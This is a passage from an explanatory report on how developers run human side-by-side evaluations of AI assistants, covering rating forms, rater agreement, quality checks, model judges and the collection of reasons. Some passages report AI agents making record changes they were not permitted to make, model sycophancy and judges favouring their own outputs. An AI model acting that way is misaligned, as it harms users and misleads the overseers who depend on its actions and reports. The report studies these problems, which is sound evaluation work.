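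Allowing ties avoids forced guesses, but raters may use them to avoid hard decisions. Luo and colleagues allowed a tie only if there was no stable winner that the rater could explain. This could happen because both responses were strong, both were weak, or their advantages cancelled out, so a tie alone does not show whether the responses were good or bad. The majority vote was a tie on 115 of 720 items.

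Sencar and colleagues therefore offered "Tie" for two responses of comparably high quality and "Both Fail" for two unsuitable ones. Their three scholars had very different thresholds for failure. On the same 150 pairs, comparing the baseline with a model trained on the new example answers, they voted as follows:

| Scholar | New model wins | Baseline wins | Tie | Both fail | New model's share of decided votes |
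|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1's leader | 35.3% | 7.3% | 25.3% | 32.0% | 83% |
| Team 2's leader | 58.0% | 14.0% | 22.0% | 6.0% | 81% |
| Team 3's leader | 60.7% | 22.0% | 12.0% | 5.3% | 73% |

The leader of Team 1 gave the new model the fewest wins because this scholar chose "Both Fail" in almost a third of the votes. When the scholar did choose between the two responses, the new model won more often than it did with either colleague. The "Both Fail" option also doesn't record which of two bad responses the rater preferred, which may matter to a developer whose users will get one or the other.

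A graded scale records how much better the winner is. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could say that either answer was slightly or much better, or that the two were about the same. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same side in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first said "much better", but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had said "slightly better". The samples are small enough that chance could explain the gap, although it is in the expected direction.

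The researchers then tested their preference model only on the "much better" pairs, which left 291 of the 673 judgments that had favoured one side. In a release test, a developer that ignored slight preferences could lose most of its evidence, because two versions of the same assistant may differ only slightly on most prompts. If it counts them, it has to decide how many slight wins equal one large one, and raters may not mean the same thing by "much".

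### Comparing responses or scoring them separately

The main alternative to a side-by-side vote is to score each response separately, say from 1 to 5. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), separate scores can miss subtle differences, and raters disagree about what each number means. Comparisons don't need a common scale, but they are more prone to position and length biases. With three or more systems, they can also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

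Model judges usually distinguish responses better when they see both together. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) used Thurstone's model to estimate that a model judge's separate scores were 4.5 times as noisy as its comparisons. But both methods were close to guessing when two responses were one point apart in quality. The judge picked the better one 55.1% of the time when comparing them, and by the same formula it would have done so about 51% of the time when scoring them separately.

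*MENLO* (2025) studies how native-like responses sound in 47 languages. Model judges predicted preferences more accurately, by as much as 18 percentage points, when given both responses together, though they still scored each response separately. A developer can therefore show responses together and ask for scores as well as a choice.

One problem with separate scores is that judges reuse the same few numbers. Chang and colleagues had 25 models score conversations one at a time, and counted a model as correct if it gave the better conversation a higher score. The least accurate, Qwen3-4B, was correct on 36.8% of pairs, but it gave both conversations the same score in 56.9%. When it gave different scores, it was right about 85% of the time. Those were probably the easier pairs, but its main problem was that it often failed to distinguish the conversations.

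Scoring responses separately is more reliable than comparing them when one has superficial features that appeal to the judge. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* tested the effect of adding such features, for example a more assertive tone, to the weaker response. Model judges' preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared responses and in about 9% when they scored them separately. Seeing two responses together may draw attention to the most obvious difference between them, whether or not it matters.

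There is less evidence from human raters. Chang and colleagues cite work from 2017 and 2018 in which comparative methods gave more reliable human judgments than rating scales. Singh and colleagues had three people score 50 pairs of stories from 1 to 5. The raters agreed very little, with alpha between 0.04 and 0.23 depending on the quality being scored, but the averages were still informative. Stories written from a single full instruction averaged 3.51 for structure, against 2.99 for stories written from instructions given bit by bit, and scored higher in 35 of the 50 pairs. Each person had scored both stories in a pair, so a generally harsh or generous rater affected both scores about equally.

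The gap in scores was 0.53 points for structure but only 0.19 for originality, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If raters had only picked the better story, their answers would not have shown where the stories differed or whether either was any good. For a release decision, the main question should probably be a comparison, but the developer should also ask raters whether the responses are good enough to use.

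### A specimen task

The developer in the invented example could give its raters the following form for the boiler prompt. Only the user's message and the two responses change across the 1,000 pairs.

> A user sent the message below to an AI assistant. Which of the two responses underneath it would serve this user better?
>
> *Write an email to my landlord. The boiler has been broken since Monday and I want a date for the repair.*
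>
> Judge for the person who wrote the message, using only what the message tells you about them. Read both responses in full before you choose. Look up any important fact you are unsure of.
>
> If each response is better in some way, give more weight to whatever comes first in this list:
>
> 1. Accuracy and safety: the response makes no false claim and gives no advice that could harm the user. Ignore slips that would not affect the user.
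> 2. Doing what was asked: it answers the request and respects any limits the user set.
> 3. Usefulness: the user could act on it, or send it, with little further work.
> 4. Clarity: it is easy to read and no longer than it needs to be. Formatting counts only if it helps the user.
>
> Your answer (choose one): The left response is better / The right response is better / Neither is better for this user
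>
> Tick any that apply: Neither response is good enough to use / Something is broken, such as missing text
>
> Choose an answer even if you tick a box, unless the problem makes it impossible to compare the responses.
>
> What decided your answer? Write one or two sentences and point to something in the responses.

Raters can tick a box for "neither response is good enough" in addition to choosing one of the three answers, so a strict rater's vote still counts. If they tick it for 200 of the 1,000 pairs, the developer learns that the candidate can win the comparison and still give many users a poor response. The form has no scale for strength of preference because the developer plans to count wins and has only one vote per pair.

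A rater would first check the long email's paragraph on the landlord's legal duties. If it misstates the law, the short email is more accurate. If it is correct, both emails are accurate and both ask for a repair date, so the rater chooses the more useful one. The rater chose the short email because, she said, the user could send it immediately. If the user had mentioned three unanswered complaints, she might have found the long email more useful.

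The developer should try the form on a few dozen pairs outside the main test and ask raters to explain how they understood it. If several read "safety" as a reason to prefer any response that includes a warning, the wording needs to change. The wording has to stay fixed once the main test begins. Otherwise, raters will answer different questions early and late in the test, and a change in the win rate may come from the new wording.

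## Who the raters are, how far they agree and how their work is checked

On the form for the boiler email, raters are asked to put accuracy first. Most people can tell whether an email is polite and ready to send, but few know what the law requires of a landlord. A developer therefore has to choose raters who can judge what it wants to measure, and then check that they judged it.

### General raters, experts and users

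Paid general raters can judge whether a response follows the request, reads clearly and suits its apparent purpose. They are weakest on specialist facts. For example, they may not be able to tell a false statement about housing law from a true one. A housing lawyer would spot the error, but she has no special authority on whether a tenant would feel comfortable sending an email the model drafted, and outside housing law she is a general rater too. Domain experts also cost more and are harder to find.

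Users know what they wanted. The tenant, for example, knows whether she has complained before and how well she gets on with her landlord. But people often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily check the response. Users who volunteer their votes may also differ from those who don't. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, criticised public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena because their anonymous visitors select themselves and often vote after very little conversation.

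A developer can use general raters for most prompts and experts for medicine, law and other specialist fields. It should report the two sets of votes separately, because a lawyer who rejects a response for a legal error and a general rater who likes its tone are judging different things.

### OpenAI's comparisons by experts

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark relies on expert raters. It has 1,320 tasks based on real work in 44 occupations, including accounting and software development (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). The experts had at least four years' experience in their occupation and 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

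For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work by models and by a human professional. They had the original request and any reference files, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model did every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, so evaluating one model took 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours of expert time. Few developers could afford to pay experts for that much work on every release.

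Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with the human professional's work. In updated results, the top model reached about 74%. The experts also gave written reasons for their choices, which a win rate doesn't include. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions.

Experts also make mistakes and disagree. When OpenAI had experts re-examine a sample of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they judged GPT-5's work to be better in 23% of their ratings and bad or catastrophic in about 29%.

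Others have since used similar designs. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors compared reviews of unpublished research papers and, in a large majority of cases, preferred the AI-written reviews to those by well-paid human experts. Former editors are well placed to make this comparison because judging reviews was part of their job.

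### How preferences differ between populations

The choice of raters affects the result even when the task needs no expertise. Petrova and colleagues at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, the participant voted on the overall winner and on four specific qualities.

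Model rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55, and in the UK it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to rank reliably, so chance explains some of these differences, but it cannot easily explain why they were about twice as large for age as for politics or ethnicity.

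The researchers weighted their results to match the US and UK censuses. A developer should instead weight its raters' judgments to match its own users. If most of its users are under 35, census weights would give older people too much influence over the release decision.

Preferences also vary in ways that a comparison of two models may never reveal. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study for Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday prompts, each with four possible responses. The researchers had prepared three of the responses to express different values, for example one traditional, one secular and one balanced. They then gave the same prompts to 21 models.

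People's choices varied widely, but the models' English responses clustered around secular values and individual autonomy. They matched only 41% of participants' preference scores. This figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because someone who clicked at random would have an average score near the middle of the scale, often outside the models' range. Even so, in 60% to 80% of cases, none of a model's four responses expressed traditional values, or none put economic and physical security first.

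Two versions of one assistant will probably share such a tendency. If a grieving user wants a response that draws on her faith and both versions offer secular condolences, she can only choose the one she dislikes less. The win rate will not show that she wanted something else, although she could tick the form's box for "neither response is good enough".

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters choose the same response. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs, without ties:

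| | Rater 2 chooses candidate | Rater 2 chooses current system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chooses candidate | 45 | 12 | 57 |
| Rater 1 chooses current system | 13 | 30 | 43 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, so raw agreement is 75%. But two people who flipped coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

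P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if the raters voted independently but each still chose each system as often overall. Here both would choose the candidate in 0.57 × 0.58 = 33.1% of pairs and the current system in 0.43 × 0.42 = 18.1%, so P_e is 51.1%. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511), or about 0.49, which means the raters achieved roughly half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

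Kappa can be low even when both raters clearly prefer the same system overall. Suppose they had both chosen the candidate 73 times and both chosen the current system twice, with the other 25 pairs split as before. Raw agreement would still be 75%, but kappa would be about zero. Each rater would have chosen the candidate about 85% of the time, and two raters choosing independently at that rate would agree about as often. The raters agree that the candidate is usually better, but not on which pairs are exceptions. A developer should therefore report raw agreement and the overall votes alongside kappa.

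Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha, which Chang and colleagues used for customer service conversations, also handles missing votes and graded scales.

### How much raters agree in practice

Experts agreed moderately in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons from 2023. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, calculated raw agreement of 66% and a kappa of 0.49. The kappa matches the one in the worked example, although raw agreement is lower, because MT-Bench had three possible answers, so experts would agree by chance only about a third of the time.

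Newer figures are often lower. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, measured agreement in 20 datasets, including several in which people compared AI outputs:

| What raters compared | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 66% | 0.49 (Fleiss's kappa) | Calderon and colleagues |
| Professional work (GDPval) | 71%, with partial credit | Not reported | Patwardhan and colleagues |
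| Chatbot responses (MultiPref) | Not reported | 0.28 (Krippendorff's alpha) | Omar and colleagues |
| AI-generated images (T2I-DPO) | Not reported | 0.12 (Krippendorff's alpha) | Omar and colleagues |
| AI-generated video (T2V-Preference) | Not reported | 0.04 (Krippendorff's alpha) | Omar and colleagues |

The GDPval figure is not directly comparable with the one for MT-Bench, because OpenAI counted it as half an agreement when one rater chose a tie and another chose a winner. The lower recent figures do not prove that raters have become worse, since the tasks and raters differ. Models have also improved, and raters disagree more when responses are close in quality. In GDPval, experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. A developer comparing two versions of one good assistant should expect agreement towards the lower end of the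 range.

### When disagreement is error and when it is taste

Calderon and colleagues list untrained or unsuitable raters, unclear instructions and the subjectivity of the task itself as causes of disagreement. An agreement statistic cannot separate them. Raw agreement of 75% could arise in two very different ways:

- One response is better in every pair, and each rater independently picks it about 85% of the time.
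- Everyone prefers the same response in half of the pairs, and taste divides people evenly over the other half.

The developer can tell rater errors from differences in taste by collecting more votes on each pair. With ten raters per pair, errors would make most pairs split about nine to one or eight to two. Differences in taste would make half the pairs unanimous and leave the rest close to five against five. Zhang, Milli and colleagues published 2,582 sets of responses with at least ten raters each, which makes this analysis possible.

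The developer can also ask raters to judge the same pairs again, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did. Raters with stable preferences should make the same choice both times, but they often won't if they are careless or find the two responses about equally good. Raters who often contradict themselves will also disagree with each other, even if their preferences are identical.

The remedy for disagreement between raters depends on its cause. If one rater missed an invented quotation, that rater's vote is wrong, and clearer instructions, more time or better-qualified raters can reduce such errors. The developer should not use these measures to remove differences in taste, because it needs to know whether a release will please some users and annoy others.

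### Checking raters' work

Quality control usually begins with a training round, in which raters judge practice pairs, compare their answers with worked explanations and ask about anything unclear. Raters may learn to copy the trainer's taste, which raises agreement but makes their votes a worse guide to what users prefer. Training should therefore correct misread instructions and missed facts, but leave raters free to differ on tone and style.

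During the main test, the developer can mix in test items, which are pairs with a known answer. For example, the two responses might be identical except that one contains an arithmetic error. A test item should never depend on taste, or the developer will dismiss careful raters for having unusual preferences.

A single test item is weak evidence, because a rater who clicks at random has a 50% chance of getting it right. If the developer requires nine correct answers out of ten, a random clicker has about a 1% chance of passing, but a careful rater who gets each item right 95% of the time will fail about 9% of the time. Lowering the requirement to eight cuts the careful rater's failure rate to about 1% but lets about 5% of random clickers through.

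Time checks, like the one Lv and colleagues used for long reports, catch raters who vote too quickly to have read the responses. Some pairs are easy to judge, though, so a fast vote is a better reason to inspect a rater's work than to delete it. Time checks can also miss raters who leave the page open while they do something else.

Petrova and colleagues monitored participants' effort while they chatted. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, flagged one-word messages, repeated pasted text and other signs of disengagement, and the software removed participants after three warnings. This affected less than 1.6% of the sample. The monitoring improved the conversations, but someone could still write thoughtful messages and then vote carelessly.

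An audit can catch more of this by having a second person, who does not know the original vote, judge a sample of each rater's pairs again. Written reasons can also help show whether the rater read the responses. The developer should set its rules for excluding raters before it sees the result, and apply them without knowing which system each rater favoured. Otherwise it may doubt mainly the raters who voted against the candidate.

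### What OpenAI's contractors told 404 Media

Two reports by the news site 404 Media in September 2026 describe how companies manage this work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the responses. One aim is to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when this is inaccurate or against their interests. The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

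A week later, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, described a much larger workforce. According to an internal document, projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors. They are not allowed to use AI to do the work, and two contractors said people had been fired for it. One of them called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another contractor admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had hired two of the people Cox interviewed, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

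Some contractors review other contractors' work, including for signs that it was done with AI. Their instructions forbid AI detection tools as unreliable. Reviewers look instead for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work, and they judge the overall pattern rather than any one clue. They must not tell the contractor what made them suspicious. Reviewers may not use AI themselves either, even to correct grammar or translate.

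Another contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes picked the worse one on purpose, to sabotage the models' training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters.

The contractors spoke anonymously, and their accounts do not establish how common any of this is. They also describe work meant to improve models, which may be checked differently from a release test. A developer can still calculate how similar behaviour would affect a comparison. Suppose careful raters would give the candidate 60% of the votes. Its share would fall to 59% if one rater in ten voted at random, and to 58% if one in ten always picked the response they thought worse. In a blind comparison, raters who deliberately pick the worse response do not know which system they are voting against, so they shrink the winner's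 lead but are unlikely to reverse it.

Raters who secretly use AI could do more harm, because a chatbot may consistently favour one system. If many raters consult the same chatbot, their votes will no longer be independent. They will also agree more often, and the developer may mistake this for careful work.

### When raters cannot check an answer

Raters who cannot verify a claim still have to vote, so they rely on what they can see. Petrova and colleagues cite earlier work which found that human feedback underrepresents factual errors and favours assertive responses. A confident but false paragraph on a landlord's duties may therefore beat a hesitant but correct one. Adding more raters who lack the same knowledge would not help, because they might agree strongly and all be wrong.

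A tie on safety is poor evidence that two systems are equally safe. Participants in the Prolific study voted for a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but only 10% of their votes for the overall winner were ties. Ordinary conversations may rarely reveal a difference in safety, or the participants may have been unable to detect one.

The most direct way to help raters is to give them access to evidence, such as source documents, a search engine or a program that runs code. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested AI agents that handled airline and retail requests and could change the companies' records. In 11 episodes, an agent made a change it was not allowed to make. A model judge passed at least ten of these episodes, and a stronger judge passed six. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was expected with whether one had occurred.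 Human raters who see only an agent's polite closing message could easily make the same mistake as the model judges.

Developers can also show raters model-written critiques that list possible errors in each response. A critique is most useful when the rater can confirm the error, such as a quotation that does not appear on the cited page. If she can't check the critique either, she is trusting the critic instead of the response. Developers should supply critiques of both responses, written by a model other than the current system or the candidate.

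OpenAI used models in a similar way to screen the tasks that GDPval's experts wrote. It told the experts to treat the feedback as a suggestion, because models make mistakes, and left the final decision to them. In a release test, the developer can measure the effect of critiques by showing them on a random half of the test items. The critiques help if raters find more of the known errors, but if raters only agree more often, they may be deferring to the model.

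### When a model judge can replace people

A model judge is much cheaper than a human rater and can compare thousands of pairs quickly. Google Cloud's *Run AutoSxS pipeline to perform pairwise model-based evaluation* describes a tool that applies fixed criteria to each pair and returns a preference, an explanation and a confidence score. Developers can check its choices against human votes, and Google recommends around 100 examples for good overall results.

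Model judges are often consistent, but they can still be inaccurate. Im's judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. *AI与人* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes a Cambridge-led study in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 undergraduate papers. The models barely changed their marks on repeated attempts, yet they matched the experts' degree class only about half the time. They also gave higher marks to longer papers with a wider vocabulary.

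*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite instead of human experts as the judge on GDPval tasks. Pairs of model judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed exactly on 72% to 77% of results, but the models could share a bias that human experts lack.

OpenAI compared its GDPval grader with human experts and found that they agreed 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader did worse on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues linked this to evidence that models often favour their own responses, which is a serious problem for release tests because the judge may be closely related to both systems.

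Calderon and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL 2025, proposed a rule for deciding when a model may replace people. Their alternative annotator test needs at least three people who have all judged the same sample, usually of 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one person, and compare that person's answer and the model's answer with those of the remaining people.
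2. Calculate how often the model matches them at least as well as the omitted person does, and how often the omitted person matches them at least as well as the model.
3. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

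Suppose two raters and the model choose the candidate, and a third rater chooses the current system. When the third rater is left out, the model matches both remaining raters and the third rater matches neither, so the model does better. When either of the other two is left out, the model and the omitted rater have made the same choice, which counts in favour of both.

Suppose that over 100 pairs, the model does better than an omitted rater on 15, worse on 15 and equally well on 70. Each is then at least as good as the other 85% of the time. With an allowance of 0.15, the results only have to show that the model's true figure is less than 15 points below the rater's, and these do. The rule can therefore accept a model that is slightly worse than a person.

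None of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tried on the full MT-Bench comparisons passed, even with the allowance for experts. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority choice most often, at 68% of the time. Low agreement between the experts probably contributed to these failures, because it makes it hard to establish whether a model or an expert represents the group better.

Omar and colleagues developed a successor that does not need the same people to judge every item. It repeatedly draws three human votes per item, replaces one with the model's vote, and checks whether agreement falls too far. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. For MultiPref, where alpha was 0.28, alpha could therefore fall to about 0.21. Replacing one vote with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised it to 0.33.

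Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% when each used its best prompting method. Results depended heavily on the task, so a pass on summaries does not justify using the same model to judge legal advice. The researchers advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once agreement fell below 0.1.

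A judge can also represent raters as a whole but fail to represent one group of them. On a dataset about the safety of conversations, four models passed when all the raters' votes were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed when Omar and colleagues required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

Neither test could use the 1,000 votes in the invented example, because each pair has only one vote. The developer would need about 100 pairs with at least three human votes each. It should also check that the judge does not favour one system. If a judge agreed with people on 90% of pairs but always erred towards the candidate, a candidate that people preferred half the time would win 60% of the judge's comparisons. This check needs far more than 100 pairs. If the judge and a rater disagree on a quarter of 100 pairs, chance alone can make the candidate's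 win rate differ by 10 points between them, and the candidate in the example is only 4 points above an even split.

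## Asking raters why: how reasons are collected and what they add

The developer in the invented example knows that its candidate won 480 comparisons and lost 400. It doesn't know why the candidate lost, so it can't tell what to fix. Suppose a tenant asks when her landlord must return her deposit. The current system's response is shorter and easier to follow, and it gives the right deadline, while the candidate's gives the wrong one. A vote for the current system could reflect any of these differences. If the developer guesses that raters dislike long answers, it may shorten the candidate's responses and leave the wrong deadline in place.

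More votes of the same kind would not resolve this. Lv and colleagues had a similar problem in training, where they considered votes on pairs of long reports too coarse to use directly as feedback. The most direct way to get more detail is to ask raters to state the reason for their choice, though people may not report their reasons accurately.

### Four ways to record a reason

Raters can write their reasons freely, pick tags from a list, rate each response on separate dimensions, or highlight the passage that mattered. For the two boiler emails, these formats would work as follows:

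| Format | What the rater might do | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Write "I could send this as it is" | Can reveal reasons nobody expected | Someone has to read and classify it |
| Tags | Tick "ready to use" | The developer can count answers at once | Misses reasons that are not on the list |
| Separate ratings | Give the short email 5 for clarity and the long one 3 | Covers qualities that did not decide the vote | Does not show which quality decided it |
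| Highlighting | Mark the sentence about the landlord's legal duties | Locates the problem exactly | Cannot mark something that is missing |

Developers can combine these formats. *Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis* (Xi, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that turns documents into slide presentations. Raters compared the content, coherence and design of two presentations based on the same document. For each criterion, they chose from five options, ranging from one presentation being significantly better to the other being significantly better. They then had to write one to three sentences and could pick up to three tags, such as "B lacks logical flow".

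The researchers developed the tag list over several rounds from common faults in automatically generated slides. A developer can build a similar list by collecting free-text reasons in a pilot and turning the most frequent ones into tags. The list should include an "other" option with a text box, because the candidate may have faults that never appeared in the pilot.

Five professionals rated the pairs after practising on 12 sample pairs and discussing their differences. The training focused on judging the three dimensions separately, since a rater who likes a presentation's design may also judge its content more favourably. Three people judged each pair, and Fleiss's kappa for their preferences was 0.78, far above the figures for chatbot comparisons. Xi and colleagues also reviewed and discussed items with low initial agreement, which may have raised this figure. The kappa covers only preferences,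 so raters who agreed on the winner may have had different reasons.

### Before or after the choice

Requiring a rater to give reasons before she votes makes her examine both responses, but it may also change her vote. She may find the short boiler email more natural without being able to say why, notice that the long one contains more information, and talk herself into choosing the long one. If she votes first, her choice is closer to an ordinary user's reaction, but she may then look for any reason that fits it.

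The chip company NVIDIA used both orders in two large public datasets of human comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored each response from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, including correctness and verbosity, then chose between the responses and explained the choice in writing. When two responses had the same score for overall helpfulness, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, a preference that separate ratings alone would not have captured.

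In the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tied the choice more closely to the scores. They told raters that their choice should be consistent with their helpfulness scores, and that "much better" required a gap of at least two points. This makes the data more consistent, but raters then partly calculate their choice from their earlier answers.

Neither dataset tests how the order of voting and explaining affects the votes. A developer could test this by randomly assigning raters to explain their choice before voting, after voting or not at all, and comparing the win rates. Without such a test, asking after the vote is probably safer for a release decision. The rater should be able to correct her vote while explaining it, but the developer should store both the original vote and the change.

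### NVIDIA's rules for reasons and votes

In 2024 Wang and colleagues gave raters little guidance on how to write a justification. The justifications averaged about four sentences, or 100 words, and followed no fixed pattern. Most raters named the better response in the first sentence, some named it only at the end, and 7.6% of justifications never named it. The researchers dropped those because they wanted text that software could process.

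The 2025 rules are much stricter. Raters had to write one or two sentences, of 10 to 50 words, and begin by saying which response was better and by how much. Wang and colleagues told them to avoid vague statements, lists, links and the first person. Raters could use a search engine but could not copy AI-generated text. They also ticked boxes for specific faults, such as incorrect information, missing information or an unwarranted refusal. The average length of a justification fell from 483 characters to 215.

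The ban on vague statements and the boxes for faults could be useful in a release test. The ban on the first person would be a mistake because it would rule out "I could send this as it is", which is a good reason for choosing an email.

In both datasets, three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three votes closest to one another and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. For example, votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be reduced to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be dropped. In 2025 the researchers also removed a pair if even one rater said that neither response was valid.

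In the 2024 data, these steps raised a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily from 0.489 to 0.843. It reached 0.878 when Wang and colleagues also removed the pairs whose average vote rounded to zero. The rules make sense for training data, where unclear examples may do harm, but in a release test they would hide real differences in taste. If four raters praise a response and a fifth notices that it cites a law that does not exist, the rules could also discard the fifth rater's vote as an outlier, even though it is the most valuable one.

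### Do reasons make judgments more careful?

The best evidence that asking for reasons adds something comes from web search. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some workers only gave a judgment, while others also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported it. The researchers collected five judgments on each of 700 pages under each condition and compared them with reference judgments from TREC, a long-running programme for evaluating search systems.

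| Measure | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss's kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The researchers ignored the pasted sentences when they calculated these figures, so the gain came from requiring workers to provide them. Three workers who gave reasons were about 90% accurate, better than five who did not. When the researchers kept only judgments supported by similar excerpts, the accuracy of the combined judgments rose from 92% to 96%.

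In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020), Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues analysed the experiment further and proposed two explanations. Having to justify an answer may encourage reflection. It may also discourage cheating, because finding a plausible excerpt for a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the task properly. The experiment can't separate these explanations or rule out that careless workers avoided the version that required more work for the same five cents. If so, the requirement selected better workers rather than improving each worker's judgment, and a developer with a fixed team of raters would gain less from it.

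The result may not fully apply to comparisons of chatbot responses. Relevance judgments had a reference answer, but no reference answer can establish whether a friendly email is better than a formal one, so asking for reasons will probably help raters more with facts than with tone. Cheating has also become easier since 2016, because a chatbot can now produce a plausible reason for any vote in seconds. NVIDIA's datasets cannot show whether the result still holds, since they have no comparison group that voted without giving reasons.

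### Detecting misread tasks

A written reason can expose a vote that the rater did not intend. In one example from McDonnell and colleagues, the search was for dogs to adopt. A worker marked a page as definitely not relevant but pasted in the line "The dogs listed here all require a new home". A second worker, who saw both the judgment and the excerpt, changed the rating and suggested that the first worker had made a mistake.

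Reasons can also reveal assumptions that the instructions did not support. Another reviewer marked down an Australian dog rescue site because they suspected that the searcher lived in the US, though the description of the search did not mention a country. A developer that saw several reasons like this could add a line to its instructions, but it could not identify the assumption from the ratings alone.

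A first judge and one reviewer together were 85% accurate, and adding three more reviewers raised this to 96%. Five workers who gave reasons without seeing one another's work reached 92%. Review therefore seems to help, but no reviewer saw a judgment without the excerpts, so some of the gain may come from knowing what another person had decided.

Raters' reasons sometimes reveal a fault in the rating form. NVIDIA's raters could not vote for a tie, but Wang and colleagues found justifications in which raters called the two responses equal. In a release test, the developer should look for reasons that contradict the vote, such as praise for the left response when the rater voted for the right one. The developer should ask the rater to confirm such a vote rather than reverse it without asking, and whoever checks the votes should not know which system each one favoured.

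### Do reasons make better training data?

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA directly tested whether training a language model to write justifications improves its preference judgments, and found that it did not. They trained one model to write a human-style justification and then name the better response, and another on the same comparisons to name the better response only. On RewardBench, a test of whether models pick the better of two responses, the model trained with justifications scored 88.1 and the other scored 90.0.

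The justifications helped in one of the four categories, which includes many close comparisons between good responses (82.2 with them, 80.0 without). They hurt most on mathematics and coding (84.9 against 90.9). The researchers suggested that a model may be better at working out why a response was preferred than at learning from people's explanations. They warned that their dataset was small, at about 6,600 comparisons, and that more structured reasons might give a different result.

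Xi and colleagues trained an automatic evaluator on both the preferences and the reasons for them. Its overall scores correlated strongly with human ratings (0.85). They did not report results for a version trained without the reasons, so the reasons may have contributed nothing.

Lv and colleagues extracted criteria from the votes instead. They trained a model to write a weighted list of criteria for each query, and rewarded it when the report that experts preferred scored higher on those criteria. On comparisons held back from training, the model's criteria identified the preferred report more reliably than generic ones did. A criterion that predicts votes well may still differ from the experts' own reasons.

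### What reasons cost

In the relevance experiment, giving reasons took experienced workers almost no extra time. Those who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. They made about half of the judgments but were only 8% of the workers, and their early tasks took much longer. Kutlu and colleagues also describe a 2007 study by Zaidan and colleagues in which highlighting reasons in film reviews doubled the time needed.

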